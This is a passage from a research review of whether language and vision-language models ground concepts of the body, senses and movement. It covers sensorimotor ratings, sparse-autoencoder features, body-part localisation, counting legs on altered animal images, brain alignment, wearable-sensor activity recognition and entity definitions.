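| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.717 | 0.846 | 0.432 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 | 0.729 | 0.495 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.292 | 0.559 | 0.326 | 0.693 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.270 | 0.297 | −0.086 | 0.491 |
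| People (estimated ceiling) | 0.974 | 0.87 | – | – |

The contrast between the tasks remained when Chlapanis and colleagues compared only the 93 words and three categories that both tasks shared. On average, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling for ratings and 32% for properties. The researchers conclude that models can recover these dimensions of meaning when a prompt names them, but don't use them the way people do when writing freely.

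The good results on ratings do not extend to movement. Larger models were generally much better on the sensory scales, but size did not reliably help with self-motion, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, scored only 0.119. Xu and colleagues' finding that models do worst on actions therefore holds for some much newer models, although this scale covers movement in general rather than particular body parts.

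The gap in the property task is probably real, but the ceiling of 0.97 may exaggerate it. Two of the researchers agreed on the labels for only 69% of a sample of the models' properties. Replacing the automatic labels with human ones barely changed the models' scores, so the automatic labeller was no worse than a person. But coders in the original study labelled the human properties, and they may have drawn the categories differently. This would lower the correlation between models and people without lowering the ceiling for people. Running the human properties through the automatic labeller would show how much this matters.

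Some of the gap may also reflect how models interpret the request. When the prompt asked for the first things an ordinary person would associate with the word, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.266 to 0.343, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Asking for 8 or 12 properties instead of 4 did not close the gap, and neither did pooling the answers of all 21 models.

### Base models on the same task

If instruction tuning teaches models how people understand concepts, tuned models should list more human-like properties than base models. Chlapanis and colleagues could compare only two pairs of small models, because other base models weren't available or produced too many unusable answers. The base and tuned models received the same prompt, which included three examples and was written as text to continue.

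| Model | Correlation with people | Properties about internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.411 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 0.369 | 17.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 0.453 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned | 0.359 | 17.6% |

Both base models were closer to people than their tuned versions were. This counts against the idea that tuning brings human-like concepts, but it is weak evidence that tuning does harm. Base models need examples to do the task, and the examples influence what they list. When the researchers chose examples that emphasised one category, the base models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points, and the tuned models' by 3 to 4. Changing the prompt also affected the tuned Gemma model's score more than switching to the base model did. The tuned model scored 0.270 with its usual chat prompt and one example. "Tuned" here covers every stage after pretraining,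 including any reinforcement learning.

### Looking for body and sense features inside the model

To find out whether models represent the senses and movement internally, Chlapanis and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders. One number in an activation usually plays a part in representing many unrelated things, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. In the simplest version, an activation x becomes

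f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ),

where f is the list of feature values, and Wₑ and bₑ are weights learned in training. The maximum sets every negative value to zero. A second set of weights rebuilds the activation from the features:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Training reduces the quantity

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance between them. An activation at the end of "For breakfast she ate a" might become 1.8 on a feature for food, 0.6 on one for mornings and 0 on thousands of others. The autoencoder doesn't name the features, so researchers, or language models they use, look at the inputs that activate a feature most and guess what it represents.

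Chlapanis and colleagues used existing autoencoders for the tuned models Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B. They collected 425 nouns, including ten for each of the 11 Lancaster scales, and had another model write ten riddle-like sentences ending in each noun. They removed the noun and recorded the features active just before it should appear. They considered a feature a candidate for a category if it was typically active for at least five of that category's nouns. Finally, they gave the models property-listing prompts for the 751 rated nouns and correlated each candidate's activation with the human ratings.

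For most scales, the best feature had a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.8 with the ratings. Picking the best of thousands of features inflates these correlations. But with 751 words, the correlation of an unrelated feature typically varies around zero by about 1/√751, or 0.04, so the highest of ten thousand would probably be only about 0.15. The best features therefore track something related to the ratings.

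The features often track something narrower or vaguer than the name of the scale. One sensory feature in Gemma 3 4B responded mostly to edible things and had a correlation of 0.575 with human ratings. A feature that correlated with self-motion (0.426) seemed to represent forceful or momentous events rather than bodily movement. Even so, the model contained sensory features that correlated positively with human ratings, while its own sensory ratings on average did not. A model like this could improve its ratings considerably by learning to use features it already has, which is another reason to doubt that a reorganised representation is needed to explain Wu and colleagues' results.

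Correlation doesn't show that the model uses a feature, so the researchers also fixed selected features at high values in Gemma 3 4B while it listed properties. Raising the sensory feature increased the share of sensorimotor properties by 5.3 percentage points, and raising the motor feature by 4.7. The effect was larger for internal states (9.4 points) and social content (14.7 points). These features can therefore influence what the model writes, but fixing one at an unusually high value doesn't show how much the model normally relies on it. A comparison with randomly chosen features would make the result more convincing. Both models were already tuned, so the test can't show when the features arose. Crosscoders, which compare features across two models, are better suited to that question.

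### Whether training on images helps

Models that learn from images as well as text might know more about bodies, since photographs show hands and feet in use. Xu and colleagues found some support for this. They measured how closely each of their 18 scales was related to vision in human ratings, then checked where GPT-4, which had trained on images, improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5. The relation to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across scales, and 26% for Gemini's improvement over the text-only PaLM 2. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, so the improvement may have other causes.

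Closer comparisons show little benefit from visual training. Yang and colleagues paired text-only models with vision-language models built from them, and tested both on 1,400 written questions about perception. In four pairs, visual training raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, and people scored 86%. Current models are far stronger, so the gap to people may have narrowed, but that doesn't affect the comparison within pairs. Questions about the body were among the hardest, along with those about symbols and geometry. Yang and colleagues attribute this to weak spatial reasoning, because the errors weren't tied to particular body parts. The questions don't test whether a model can find a hand in a picture, which is a different skill.

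Other paired comparisons also show no advantage from multimodal training. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which they describe as more multimodal than GPT-4, matched people less well on vision (0.439 against 0.690) and touch (0.604 against 0.697). Chlapanis and colleagues found that the text-only Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave more human-like ratings than the vision-language versions of the same sizes. The versions may differ in other parts of their training, so this doesn't prove that training on images makes ratings less human-like.

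Yang and colleagues' results also allow a small comparison of a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Qwen2-7B answered 49.4% of the questions correctly before tuning and 47.8% after. Accuracy rose by 4.8 points on hearing, touch, taste and smell but fell by 4.1 points on the visual questions, which include those about the body. In a separate test, the researchers checked whether a sensory word such as "small" was closer in the model's last layer to its synonym "little" than to its opposite, "big". This was true for 63.3% of the 349 words in the base model and 66.2% in the tuned model, a difference of about ten words.

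## Finding and counting body parts in images

Ratings of words show what a model has learned about body parts from text. Pictures allow a stricter test, because the position of a knee or the number of legs on a dog can be checked against the image. Tests of finding and counting have produced nearly opposite results. A modest tuned model could find body parts that were left out of its training data, while much stronger models couldn't count the legs of a five-legged dog.

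### Tuning a model to locate a knee

In *LocLLM*, Wang, Xuan and Zhang (2024) tuned a language model to find points on the human body. The input is a picture of one person, the name of a body part, a sentence describing where that part is on the body, and a question asking for its location in the picture. For the left knee, the sentence describes the joint as connecting the thigh to the lower leg and lying between the left hip and the left ankle. The output is ordinary text, such as "[0.412, 0.705]", which gives the position as fractions of the picture's width and height.

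An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A single layer, the projector, converts them into the form that the language model uses for tokens. The language model, Vicuna-7B, then processes the picture and the text together. The researchers trained the projector on 595,000 captioned pictures. They then trained it further on COCO, along with small LoRA adapters in the encoder and the language model. COCO is a public collection of photographs in which annotators have marked 17 points on each of about 150,000 people. Vicuna was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures what it learned from this additional tuning.

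The model is trained with the usual next-token loss, which doesn't measure how far a predicted number is from the true one. If the true value is 0.401, an answer of 0.399 has three wrong digits, although the two points are almost in the same place. The model still learned to treat such numbers as close. In 111 cases with a true value between 0.395 and 0.405, all its answers fell between 0.361 and 0.434.

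### Parts missing from the training data

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the right elbow, left wrist, left knee and right ankle from the training data and then tested the model on all 17 points. The score, average precision, depends on how close the predicted points are to the labelled ones. For one person, the similarity is

OKS = (1/n) · Σ exp(−dᵢ² / (2s²kᵢ²)),

where n is the number of labelled points, dᵢ is the error for point i, s is the person's size in the picture, and kᵢ allows larger errors for parts that are hard to place exactly. A perfect prediction adds 1 to the sum and a distant one adds almost 0. Average precision is roughly the share of people whose similarity reaches a threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

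LocLLM scored 67.1 when it trained without the four parts and 72.4 when it trained on all 17. It could hardly have reached 67.1 without finding many of the withheld points. A model that placed the other 13 perfectly and missed these four by a wide margin would have a similarity of 13/17, or 0.76. That passes the six thresholds up to 0.75 and fails the four above, for a score of about 60, and LocLLM was far from perfect even on the points it had trained on.

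The researchers also built a simpler system on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It combined CLIP's representations of the picture and the description, then used another network to mark the part's likely location. Trained without the four parts, this baseline scored only 43.0. In the paper's examples, it put the left knee on the right knee, the pelvis on the right hip and the neck on the nose. A model relying on surface alignment would make errors like these, matching each unfamiliar description to a similar familiar part. LocLLM, trained on the same body parts, avoided them. The two systems differ in their image encoders, language components and output formats, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

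The left knee is fairly close to the training data, which included the right knee and left-side parts such as the left hip, so the model only had to combine "left" with "knee". The pelvis and neck are harder because COCO has no labels for them. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on all 17 COCO points and tested it on these two parts in MPII, another set of photographs. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within half a head's length of the label.

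| Body part | In the training data | LocLLM | CLIP baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder | Yes | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Elbow | Yes | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| Hip | Yes | 89.8% | 87.5% |
| Knee | Yes | 88.0% | 84.7% |
| Pelvis | No | 43.6% | 1.7% |
| Neck | No | 36.9% | 5.6% |

LocLLM found fewer than half of the unfamiliar parts, but it did far better on them than the baseline. The two systems performed nearly the same on familiar parts, so a test limited to those parts would not have shown the difference.

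### Whether the description gives the answer away

The descriptions place the pelvis between the left and right hips and the neck between the shoulders. A model that can find hips could therefore locate a pelvis by averaging their positions. For example, hips at (0.42, 0.55) and (0.54, 0.57) have a midpoint of (0.48, 0.56). Such a model would be using the content of an unfamiliar instruction, which is more than surface alignment, though it would need a concept of "between" rather than of a pelvis. Vicuna may also have learned what a pelvis is from pretraining, in which case it might not need the description.

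Wang and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out the descriptions only with all 17 parts in the training data, and the score fell from 72.4 to 70.8. For unfamiliar parts, an informative experiment would keep the tuned model fixed and change the wording at test time.

| Prompt | If the model relies on the description | If it relies on the name |
|---|---|---|
| "Pelvis", no description | Fails | Finds the pelvis |
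| Invented name, pelvis description | Finds the pelvis | Fails |
| "Pelvis", neck description | Points to the neck | Finds the pelvis |
| "Pelvis", its description in scrambled order | Becomes less accurate | Finds the pelvis |

Scrambling keeps the words "hip", "left" and "right" but removes the relation between them. If accuracy stayed the same for an invented name with a scrambled description, the model would probably be responding to the individual words rather than the sentence's meaning. LocLLM found hips about 90% of the time but the pelvis only 44% of the time, so either it didn't average the hip positions reliably or MPII's annotators put the pelvis somewhere else. Scoring the midpoint of LocLLM's hip predictions would help distinguish these explanations.

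### Later localisation models

*PoseLLM* (2025) kept most of LocLLM's design but used a two-layer projector, which raised the best COCO score from 77.4 to 77.8. *LLaVA-Pose* (2025) tuned a general vision-language model on conversations and questions about people's poses and actions. It tests whether a model can describe and reason about poses, not whether it can find body parts that the training data left out.

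Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extended localisation to animals and objects in *KptLLM++*. Their models first specify the part to be located and then give its position. An earlier version, trained only on the cattle family, scored 62.2 in average precision on the dog family, against 46.9 for an earlier text-guided method. The test used new animals but the same 17 body points as the training.

KptLLM++ enlarged the training data to more than 500,000 examples. Accuracy on AnimalPose, a dataset kept out of training, rose from 59.1% to 79.2%. However, the new training data included several other animal collections, so the model had probably trained on other pictures of dogs, cats, cows, horses and sheep, the only animals in AnimalPose.

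A harder test of the earlier version left whole groups of objects out of training and gave the model one labelled picture as a guide. The model found 46.2% of the points on vehicles and 54.1% on furniture. CapeFormer, a specialised method without a large language model, found 45.4% and 52.5%. The language model's knowledge therefore helped little with objects very unlike those in training, at least when a picture defined the points.

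Yang and colleagues also reversed the task by marking a point and asking the model to name it. LLaVA, a general vision-language model that was already instruction-tuned, was right 3% of the time. After tuning on this task it reached 72% on kinds of object absent from the training data, and the researchers' own model reached 83%. Part of LLaVA's gain may reflect learning which names the test accepts rather than a new ability, since names such as "left eye" recur across many animals.

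### Animals with an extra leg

Counting legs should be easier than giving their coordinates to three decimal places. However, a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without counting. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) separates counting from recall with counterfactual images, which show a familiar thing with one fact changed.

The researchers had one AI model list 100 well-known animals and another generate a side view of each, then add a leg. People checked the results and kept only clear pictures with exactly one extra leg. This left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, each at three resolutions. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

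The five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) were right 2.12% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 scored 9.5% and the others less than 1%. About 94% of all answers gave the animal's usual number of legs, so the models were repeating a memorised fact about each animal rather than memorised answers to the test pictures. GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later in 2025, did little better, scoring 4.8% and 2.6%.

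### Poor eyesight or stored knowledge

Human viewers counted the legs of altered animals correctly 94% of the time after seeing a picture for two seconds, and 50% of the time after a fifth of a second, so the extra legs were visible enough to count. All five models also scored 100% on a small set of unaltered pictures, but this is weak evidence of visual ability, because recalling the usual number of legs gives the right answer there.

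Vo and colleagues tested whether information about an extra leg reaches the language model in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. They trained probes on its activations to distinguish four-legged animals from five-legged ones. The probes were 95% accurate on the image encoder's output and 89% accurate on the last layer of the language model. The model's own answers were 50% accurate, which is chance, and it answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

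This suggests that stored knowledge outweighs what the encoder detects, but there are two complications. The five-legged pictures seem to have gone through an extra round of editing, so the probes may have picked up traces of the editing instead of the legs. Editing the four-legged pictures without changing their legs would control for this. The model was also right on only 66% of pictures of four or five rectangles. Rectangles have no usual number, so this small model is poor at counting even when stored knowledge can't mislead it.

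Another experiment points to both causes in larger models. Vo and colleagues gave the models examples of normal and altered animals, along with a hint that the test animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, so it could often count the legs when told that the number was unusual. For o4-mini, the share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, with most answers now wrong in some other way.

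The best results came from models trained to point, which connects counting with localisation. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters, returns a list of coordinates, and counting them gave the right answer 74% of the time. Two Molmo models, which can answer with or without pointing, were right 83% and 90% of the time when they pointed. The pictures they pointed on may have been easier, but Moondream pointed on every picture, so this can't explain its score. Telling the five general models to locate each leg before counting raised their average only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

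Training a model to point changes more than its output format, because a model that has to give a position for every leg can't answer just from the fact that dogs have four. LocLLM's success and the general models' failure may therefore depend less on what the models have learned about legs than on whether the task lets them answer without using the picture.

### Newer models and other objects

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents a wider test with 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The pairs cover 379 subjects, including animals, buildings, flags and food, with changes such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. On multiple-choice questions, 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although these figures use the majority answer of 25 people for each picture,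 which removes individual slips.

Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy on normal pictures (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models did better on the altered pictures, Gemma 4 31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8 27B with 62.1%. In 77% of all errors on altered pictures, the models answered with the usual number of body parts. These results are for models with reasoning turned off and don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

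CounterCount has many changes that are easier to notice than one extra leg, so the rise from about 2% to about 50% doesn't measure progress between generations of models. Accuracy on CounterCount ranged from 20% for insects and other crawling creatures to 82% for buildings. The answer format doesn't explain the rise, since average accuracy was 46.8% when the models had to supply the number themselves.

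Models gave the usual number more often when the researchers had removed a part (64–67% of the time) than when they had added one (22–36%). Some of the answers about removed parts may be reasonable, because a viewer who sees a dog with three legs may assume that the fourth is out of sight. This doesn't explain why a model would answer "four" when the picture shows five legs.

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried several changes to make the models rely more on the picture.

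| Change | Models tested | Gain in accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject's name with a general word, such as "animal" | 16 | About 0 points |
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warning that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Turning on reasoning | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increasing attention to the parts to count | 14 | 3.3 points |

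The first row suggests that recognising the animal in the picture is enough to make a model give the usual number, even if the question doesn't name the animal. The other gains support the researchers' view that models have some visual evidence that they fail to use. But the gains are small, and the gain from attention is the best of 12 settings for each model, so it may be inflated. Most of the errors remained after each change, so many of them could simply be failures of perception.

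Neither counting study compared models before and after instruction tuning. The association between dogs and four legs almost certainly comes from pretraining, where it is useful and nearly always correct. The studies show that large amounts of later training did not reliably make the models base their counts on the picture.

### Comparing activations with brain recordings

Some researchers have looked for task concepts by comparing models with brains. *Correlating Instruction-Tuning (in Multi-Modal Models) with Vision-Language Processing (in the Brain)* (Oota, Jindal and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans of four people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs. The researchers gave the same photographs to three instruction-tuned vision-language models with ten instructions, such as to write a caption, name the main colour or count the animals.

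For each photograph and instruction, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the model's answer. They used a linear formula to predict activity at each point in the brain's visual areas from these averages, fitting it on 9,000 photographs per person and testing it on another 1,000. Brain alignment is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, adjusted for how well one person's scans predict another's.

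The instructions about counting and recognition produced distinct activations. Activations from the question about people best predicted brain areas that respond to complex content such as faces and places, while those from listing food and counting animals better matched areas that process simpler visual features. For colour, position and type of scene, the researchers report similar patterns whatever the instruction, and conclude that the models need to separate such concepts better.

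The grouping of the instructions weakens this contrast. The researchers put the question about people in both the counting and recognition groups. Colour, position and scene had only one instruction each, so they could not compare instructions within those groups. But when they compared all ten instructions, the one about colour was the best predictor of early visual areas in two of the three models.

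Oota and colleagues also measured how much the instructions had in common. If activations from two instructions have alignments A₁ and A₂ separately and A₁₂ when combined, the shared part is

A₁ + A₂ − A₁₂.

For example, if the alignment is 0.6 for one instruction, 0.5 for another and 0.7 for both together, the shared part is 0.4, leaving 0.2 specific to the first instruction and 0.1 to the second. In the model they analysed this way, most of the alignment was shared, especially between writing a caption and answering "What is in this image?" So the activations contained a good deal of general information about the photograph whatever the task was.

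Brain alignment can't show that a model has a task concept. The people in the scanner were looking at photographs, not following the models' instructions, so their brain activity doesn't directly show what counting or naming colours should look like. An answer such as "There are two dogs" also contains information about dogs, which could predict activity in a viewer's brain even if the model and the viewer don't count in the same way. CLIP's representations of human-written captions, for example, predicted the scans about as well as the tuned models did.

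The study also doesn't show what instruction tuning contributed. It mainly compared the models with untrained copies, which had random weights, and with different models, not with the same models before instruction tuning. The researchers didn't test whether changing the models' activations would change their answers. A model could predict these scans well and still answer "four" for a five-legged dog, because nearly every dog in an ordinary photograph has four legs.

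## Recognising activities from wearable sensors

A wristwatch with sensors can record arm movement and heart rate. Several groups have trained models to connect such recordings with words like "running" and "yoga". This gives the words a form of grounding, but the models may still lack a concept of running that carries over to new activities, sensor positions or descriptions.

### From sensor readings to words

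An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, often tens or hundreds of times a second. When a watch lies still, its accelerometer's three readings combine to about 9.8 metres per second squared, the acceleration due to gravity. When the wearer walks, the readings rise and fall with each step. At 20 readings a second, a five-second recording is a table of 100 rows and three columns. The same activity can produce very different tables. *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists body mechanics, clothing, the device, and the sensor's position and orientation among the causes.

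The simplest way to give such data to a language model is to write the numbers into the prompt, but Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SensorLM* that one day of minute-by-minute readings from a watch would fill more than 200,000 tokens. Researchers therefore often train a sensor encoder, a network that compresses a recording into a few lists of numbers. They can compare its output with that of a text encoder, or insert it into a language model as LocLLM does with pictures.

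### How SensorLM learns

SensorLM compares recordings with text. It was trained on nearly 2.5 million days of data from 103,643 users of Fitbit and Pixel watches. Each day is a table of 26 features, such as heart rate, step count and skin temperature, over 1,440 minutes. The encoder splits the table into 1,872 blocks (13 × 144), each covering two features over ten minutes, and processes them with a transformer.

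The recordings came without descriptions, so a program generated captions from templates. Some captions describe a trend, such as a falling heart rate between two times. Others name an activity, as in "Outdoor Bike recorded between minute 1121 and 1133".

The first training objective is contrastive, meaning that it rewards the model for matching each recording to its own caption rather than to others. If sᵢ is the encoder's output for recording i and vⱼ is the text encoder's output for caption j, half of this loss is

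L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(sᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(sim(sᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ],

where sim measures how similar two outputs are, N is the number of pairs in a training batch (1,024) and τ is 0.01. The other half matches captions to recordings in the same way. Because τ is so small, slight differences count. If the right caption's similarity is 0.02 higher than a wrong one's, its weight is e², or about 7.4, times as large. The second objective is captioning, in which a decoder predicts each token of the caption from the recording and the earlier tokens.

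SensorLM's training pairs contain descriptions but no requests for the model to interpret, so training on them is not instruction tuning in the strict sense. SensorLM can show whether training on sensor data and text produces general concepts of activities, but not whether instruction tuning does.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 30 sentences for each activity and averaged their text encodings. They then classified each recording as the activity whose average was closest to it. With 20 activities, SensorLM's accuracy averaged over the activities was 31%, against 5% for guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the data as a table in its prompt, scored 7%. SensorLM's AUROC was 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a random recording of an activity matches the activity's name better than a random recording of something else does.

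Zhang and colleagues call this result zero-shot because they trained no classifier for the test. But the training captions named activities, so SensorLM had already learned which recordings went with these names. Versions trained on captions without activity names performed at about chance level, with an AUROC of about 0.5. The 20-activity score is therefore little evidence of how SensorLM handles new concepts.

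### Nine activities left out of training

In a separate experiment on new concepts, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of SensorLM on a restricted set of activities and tested it only on nine others: snowboarding, mountain biking, racquetball, yoga, paddleboarding, badminton, dancing, calisthenics and basketball. They computed an AUROC for each activity against the rest. They describe the results as impressive and conclude that the model learned the broader concept of activities and did not merely memorise the training set.

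The experiment rules out recall of stored pairs, since the training data contained no recordings of these activities with their names. But Zhang and colleagues found that the model recognised activities better when they resembled a trained one, as snowboarding resembles skiing. All nine plausibly resemble something in the training set. Mountain biking is close to cycling, racquetball and badminton to tennis, paddleboarding to kayaking, yoga to Pilates, dancing to aerobics, calisthenics to bootcamp classes, and basketball to the general category "Playing Sports".

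A model could therefore do well by treating "snowboarding" as another word for skiing. Suppose recordings of both sports have a similarity of 0.6 to the word "snowboarding", and all other recordings have 0.2. The AUROC for snowboarding against the other eight new activities would be a perfect 1. It would be 0.5 against skiing, but the test contained no skiing recordings, so this confusion would not have lowered the score.

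It is also unclear where the text encoder got the meaning of the new names. "Mountain Bike" contains the trained word "Bike", but "snowboarding" has no such overlap with "skiing". Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the encoder was pretrained on ordinary text. If it was, it may have already represented the two sports as similar, so that the sensor training only had to supply what skiing looks like in the sensor data.

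SensorLM's results on broad categories are weaker than one would expect from a model with general concepts. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the full version, trained on all activities, could separate locomotion (such as walking, running and hiking) from stationary exercise (such as yoga and weightlifting). It was right 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing, even though its input included step counts. It did better at telling apart four kinds of gym machine (51%, against 25% for guessing). The broad categories may have been hard partly because each recording covers a whole day, and people who do yoga also walk, and partly because the captions were unlikely to contain a word like "locomotion".

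### Ruling out the nearest label

The easiest control would be to add similar activities back into the test. The full version of SensorLM distinguished hiking, mountain biking, skiing and snowboarding with 53% accuracy. Running the same test on the version that never trained on snowboarding or mountain biking would show whether it can tell each of them from similar activities.

A harder test is to withhold whole families of activities, such as all snow sports, or cycling together with mountain biking and indoor spinning. A model that still recognised snowboarding could not be relying on what it had learned about skiing, so it would have to combine other things it had learned, such as what cold skin and a rapid loss of altitude suggest. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the remaining data might contain too little about snow or slopes for any model to succeed.

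Researchers could also compare SensorLM with a simple system that classifies recordings into the trained activities only, then gives each new name the score of the trained activity with the most similar name. If this system did as well as SensorLM on the nine new activities, there would be no reason to credit SensorLM with a broader concept.

The name and description changes suggested for LocLLM would also work here. Researchers could replace "snowboarding" with an invented word, defined as sliding sideways down a snowy slope on one board, or give that definition to "yoga". A model that understands definitions should pick out the snowboarders in both cases.

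Finally, researchers can move the sensor to another part of the body. Someone who runs with a watch on the ankle instead of the wrist is still running, but the readings are very different. A model that fails this test may have a concept of running but be unable to interpret ankle data, so the test is more informative when the model succeeds.

In *ActivityNarrated*, Ray, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to this last control. They recorded 22 people wearing up to 15 motion sensors and collected written descriptions of what the people were doing. Their model turns every two seconds of data from a sensor into one of 128 motion tokens. A small trained network converts these tokens into a form that Qwen 2.5 7B, whose weights stay fixed, can process. The prompt asks for a description of the activity and states which body positions the data come from.

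On people it had not trained on, the model's first choice from a list of descriptions counted as correct 36.2% of the time. This fell to 32.5% when the sensor positions were also new. SensorLM, adapted to the same data, fell from 24.7% to 22.0%. Both models lost only about a tenth of their score, so a lot of what they had learned did not depend on particular positions. With 15 positions on the body, however, a withheld position may have a close neighbour in training, such as the other wrist, which is a problem similar to the nearest-label one.

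Training on many sensor positions also helped with positions the model had seen in training. Tested with only the right wrist sensor, a model trained on all 15 positions scored 29.8%, while one trained on that wrist alone scored 17.2%. Variety may explain the difference, as it did in the string-rewriting experiments, but the model trained on all positions also had far more data.

### Explanations with the wrong evidence

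Training is closer to instruction tuning when the model receives a recording with a written instruction and learns to produce a response. *TRACE-TS* (Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to explain which activity a recording shows and then name it. A sensor encoder with fixed weights turns the recording into eight memory tokens. Small trained adapters let each layer of a fixed language model, Gemma 4 4B, use these tokens. The loss covers only the response, as in ordinary instruction tuning, but the instruction is always the same.

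To write the training explanations, Rastogi and colleagues trained a separate classifier and identified which parts of each signal most affected the classifier's answer. A larger language model then turned these parts into a chain of observations and inferences, such as inferring "walking" from rhythmic arm movement. The tuned system averaged 84.4% accuracy on seven public datasets, compared with 81.1% for the best specialised model without a language model and 66.7% for SensorLLM, an earlier system built on a language model.

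Most of this ability came from the sensor encoder. Replacing Gemma with a Llama or Qwen model of similar size changed the average by less than one point, while replacing the encoder lowered it to 65.0%. The encoder had learned to represent sensor data before the researchers connected it to a language model.

Largely wrong explanations also did little harm to accuracy. When Rastogi and colleagues shuffled the evidence so that training explanations cited random parts of the signal, accuracy fell only to 82.2%, though the match between the model's stated observations and reference ones fell from 21.5 to 8.7 on a 100-point scale. Kung and Peng saw something similar when they tuned models on false examples. The layout of the explanations mattered far more than the evidence. Rewriting the correct explanations as ordinary paragraphs lowered accuracy to 63.9%, below the 79.0% of a version trained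 on activity names alone.

These results suggest that the system learned to recognise activities and to write explanations as two partly separate skills. The results cover only activities that appeared in training. Correct evidence might matter more for a new activity, where the model could not rely on a familiar pattern.

### Entity names and their definitions

Researchers have tested definitions more directly in entity recognition, where a model must find every mention of a given type of thing in a text, such as people or chemical compounds. In *Show Less, Instruct More*, Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues (2024) found that several leading systems had been trained on 52 of the 55 entity types in two standard benchmarks. Their own system, SLIMER, is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned on data that include only four of the 55. Its prompt gives the type's name, a definition, and guidelines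 on what to include.

They also tested the systems on BUSTER, a set of financial documents with types that none of the systems had trained on, such as "buying company". The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| System | Benchmark types seen in training | Average F1, two benchmarks | F1, BUSTER |
|---|---|---|---|
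| GNER-T5, names | 95% | 69.1 | 27.9 |
| UniNER, names | 95% | 53.4 | 34.8 |
| UniNER, definitions instead of names | at least 95% | 45.0 | 33.6 |
| SLIMER, names only | 7% | 51.3 | 40.4 |
| SLIMER, names and definitions | 7% | 54.0 | 45.3 |

GNER-T5 went from the best score to the worst when the types were new. Familiar names probably account for much of its lead on the benchmarks. Its drop on BUSTER is probably also due to the length of the documents, because the system can process only 150 words at a time.

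Definitions raised SLIMER's score on BUSTER by about 5 points, but the size of this gain is uncertain because the score without definitions varied by about as much across only three training runs. Their effect also varied widely between entity types. The score rose from 23 to 59 for "trailer" in a set of questions about films, but fell from 33 to 28 for "amenity" in restaurant searches.

SLIMER's definitions also contained more than the meaning of a word. GPT-3.5 wrote them after seeing three labelled examples of each type from the relevant dataset, and the guidelines for "amenity" list "reservation" and "upscale place" as examples. Some of the gain may therefore come from hints about the answers.

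UniNER's second version is closer to the renamed-label control, because it replaced the names with definitions. This lowered the score by 8.4 points on the benchmarks, where the names were familiar, but by only 1.2 on BUSTER. When every entity type is weighted equally, the loss on BUSTER was 5.8 points. These results fit the idea that names help most when a model has trained on them, but Zamai and colleagues note that UniNER's definitions were short and inconsistent. Pairing invented names with SLIMER's fuller definitions would be a better test, as long as whoever wrote the definitions had not seen the test data.

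### Memorised sensor data

If an instruction-tuned model recognised activities from raw numbers without training for the task, that would be impressive evidence of transfer, provided it had not already seen the data. Many of the datasets used for such tests have been on the internet for years. Haresamudram and Shanbhogue (2024), in *Large Language Models Memorize Sensor Datasets! Implications on Human Activity Recognition Research*, checked whether GPT-4 could reproduce five of them.

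Their completion test starts by choosing a random point in a data file and copying ten consecutive rows into the prompt. The prompt also contains seven worked examples from the same file, each with ten rows and the row that follows. GPT-4 then has to supply the next row exactly as it appears in the file. The researchers repeated this 25 times and compared each answer with the true row, using

ratio = 1 − d / (m + n),

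where d is the number of characters one would have to add, delete or replace to turn one row into the other, and m and n are the lengths of the rows. If GPT-4 writes 9.8443 instead of 9.8441, then d is 1 and the ratio is 1 − 1/12, or 0.92. By this formula, two rows of equal length that differ at every position can still score 0.5.

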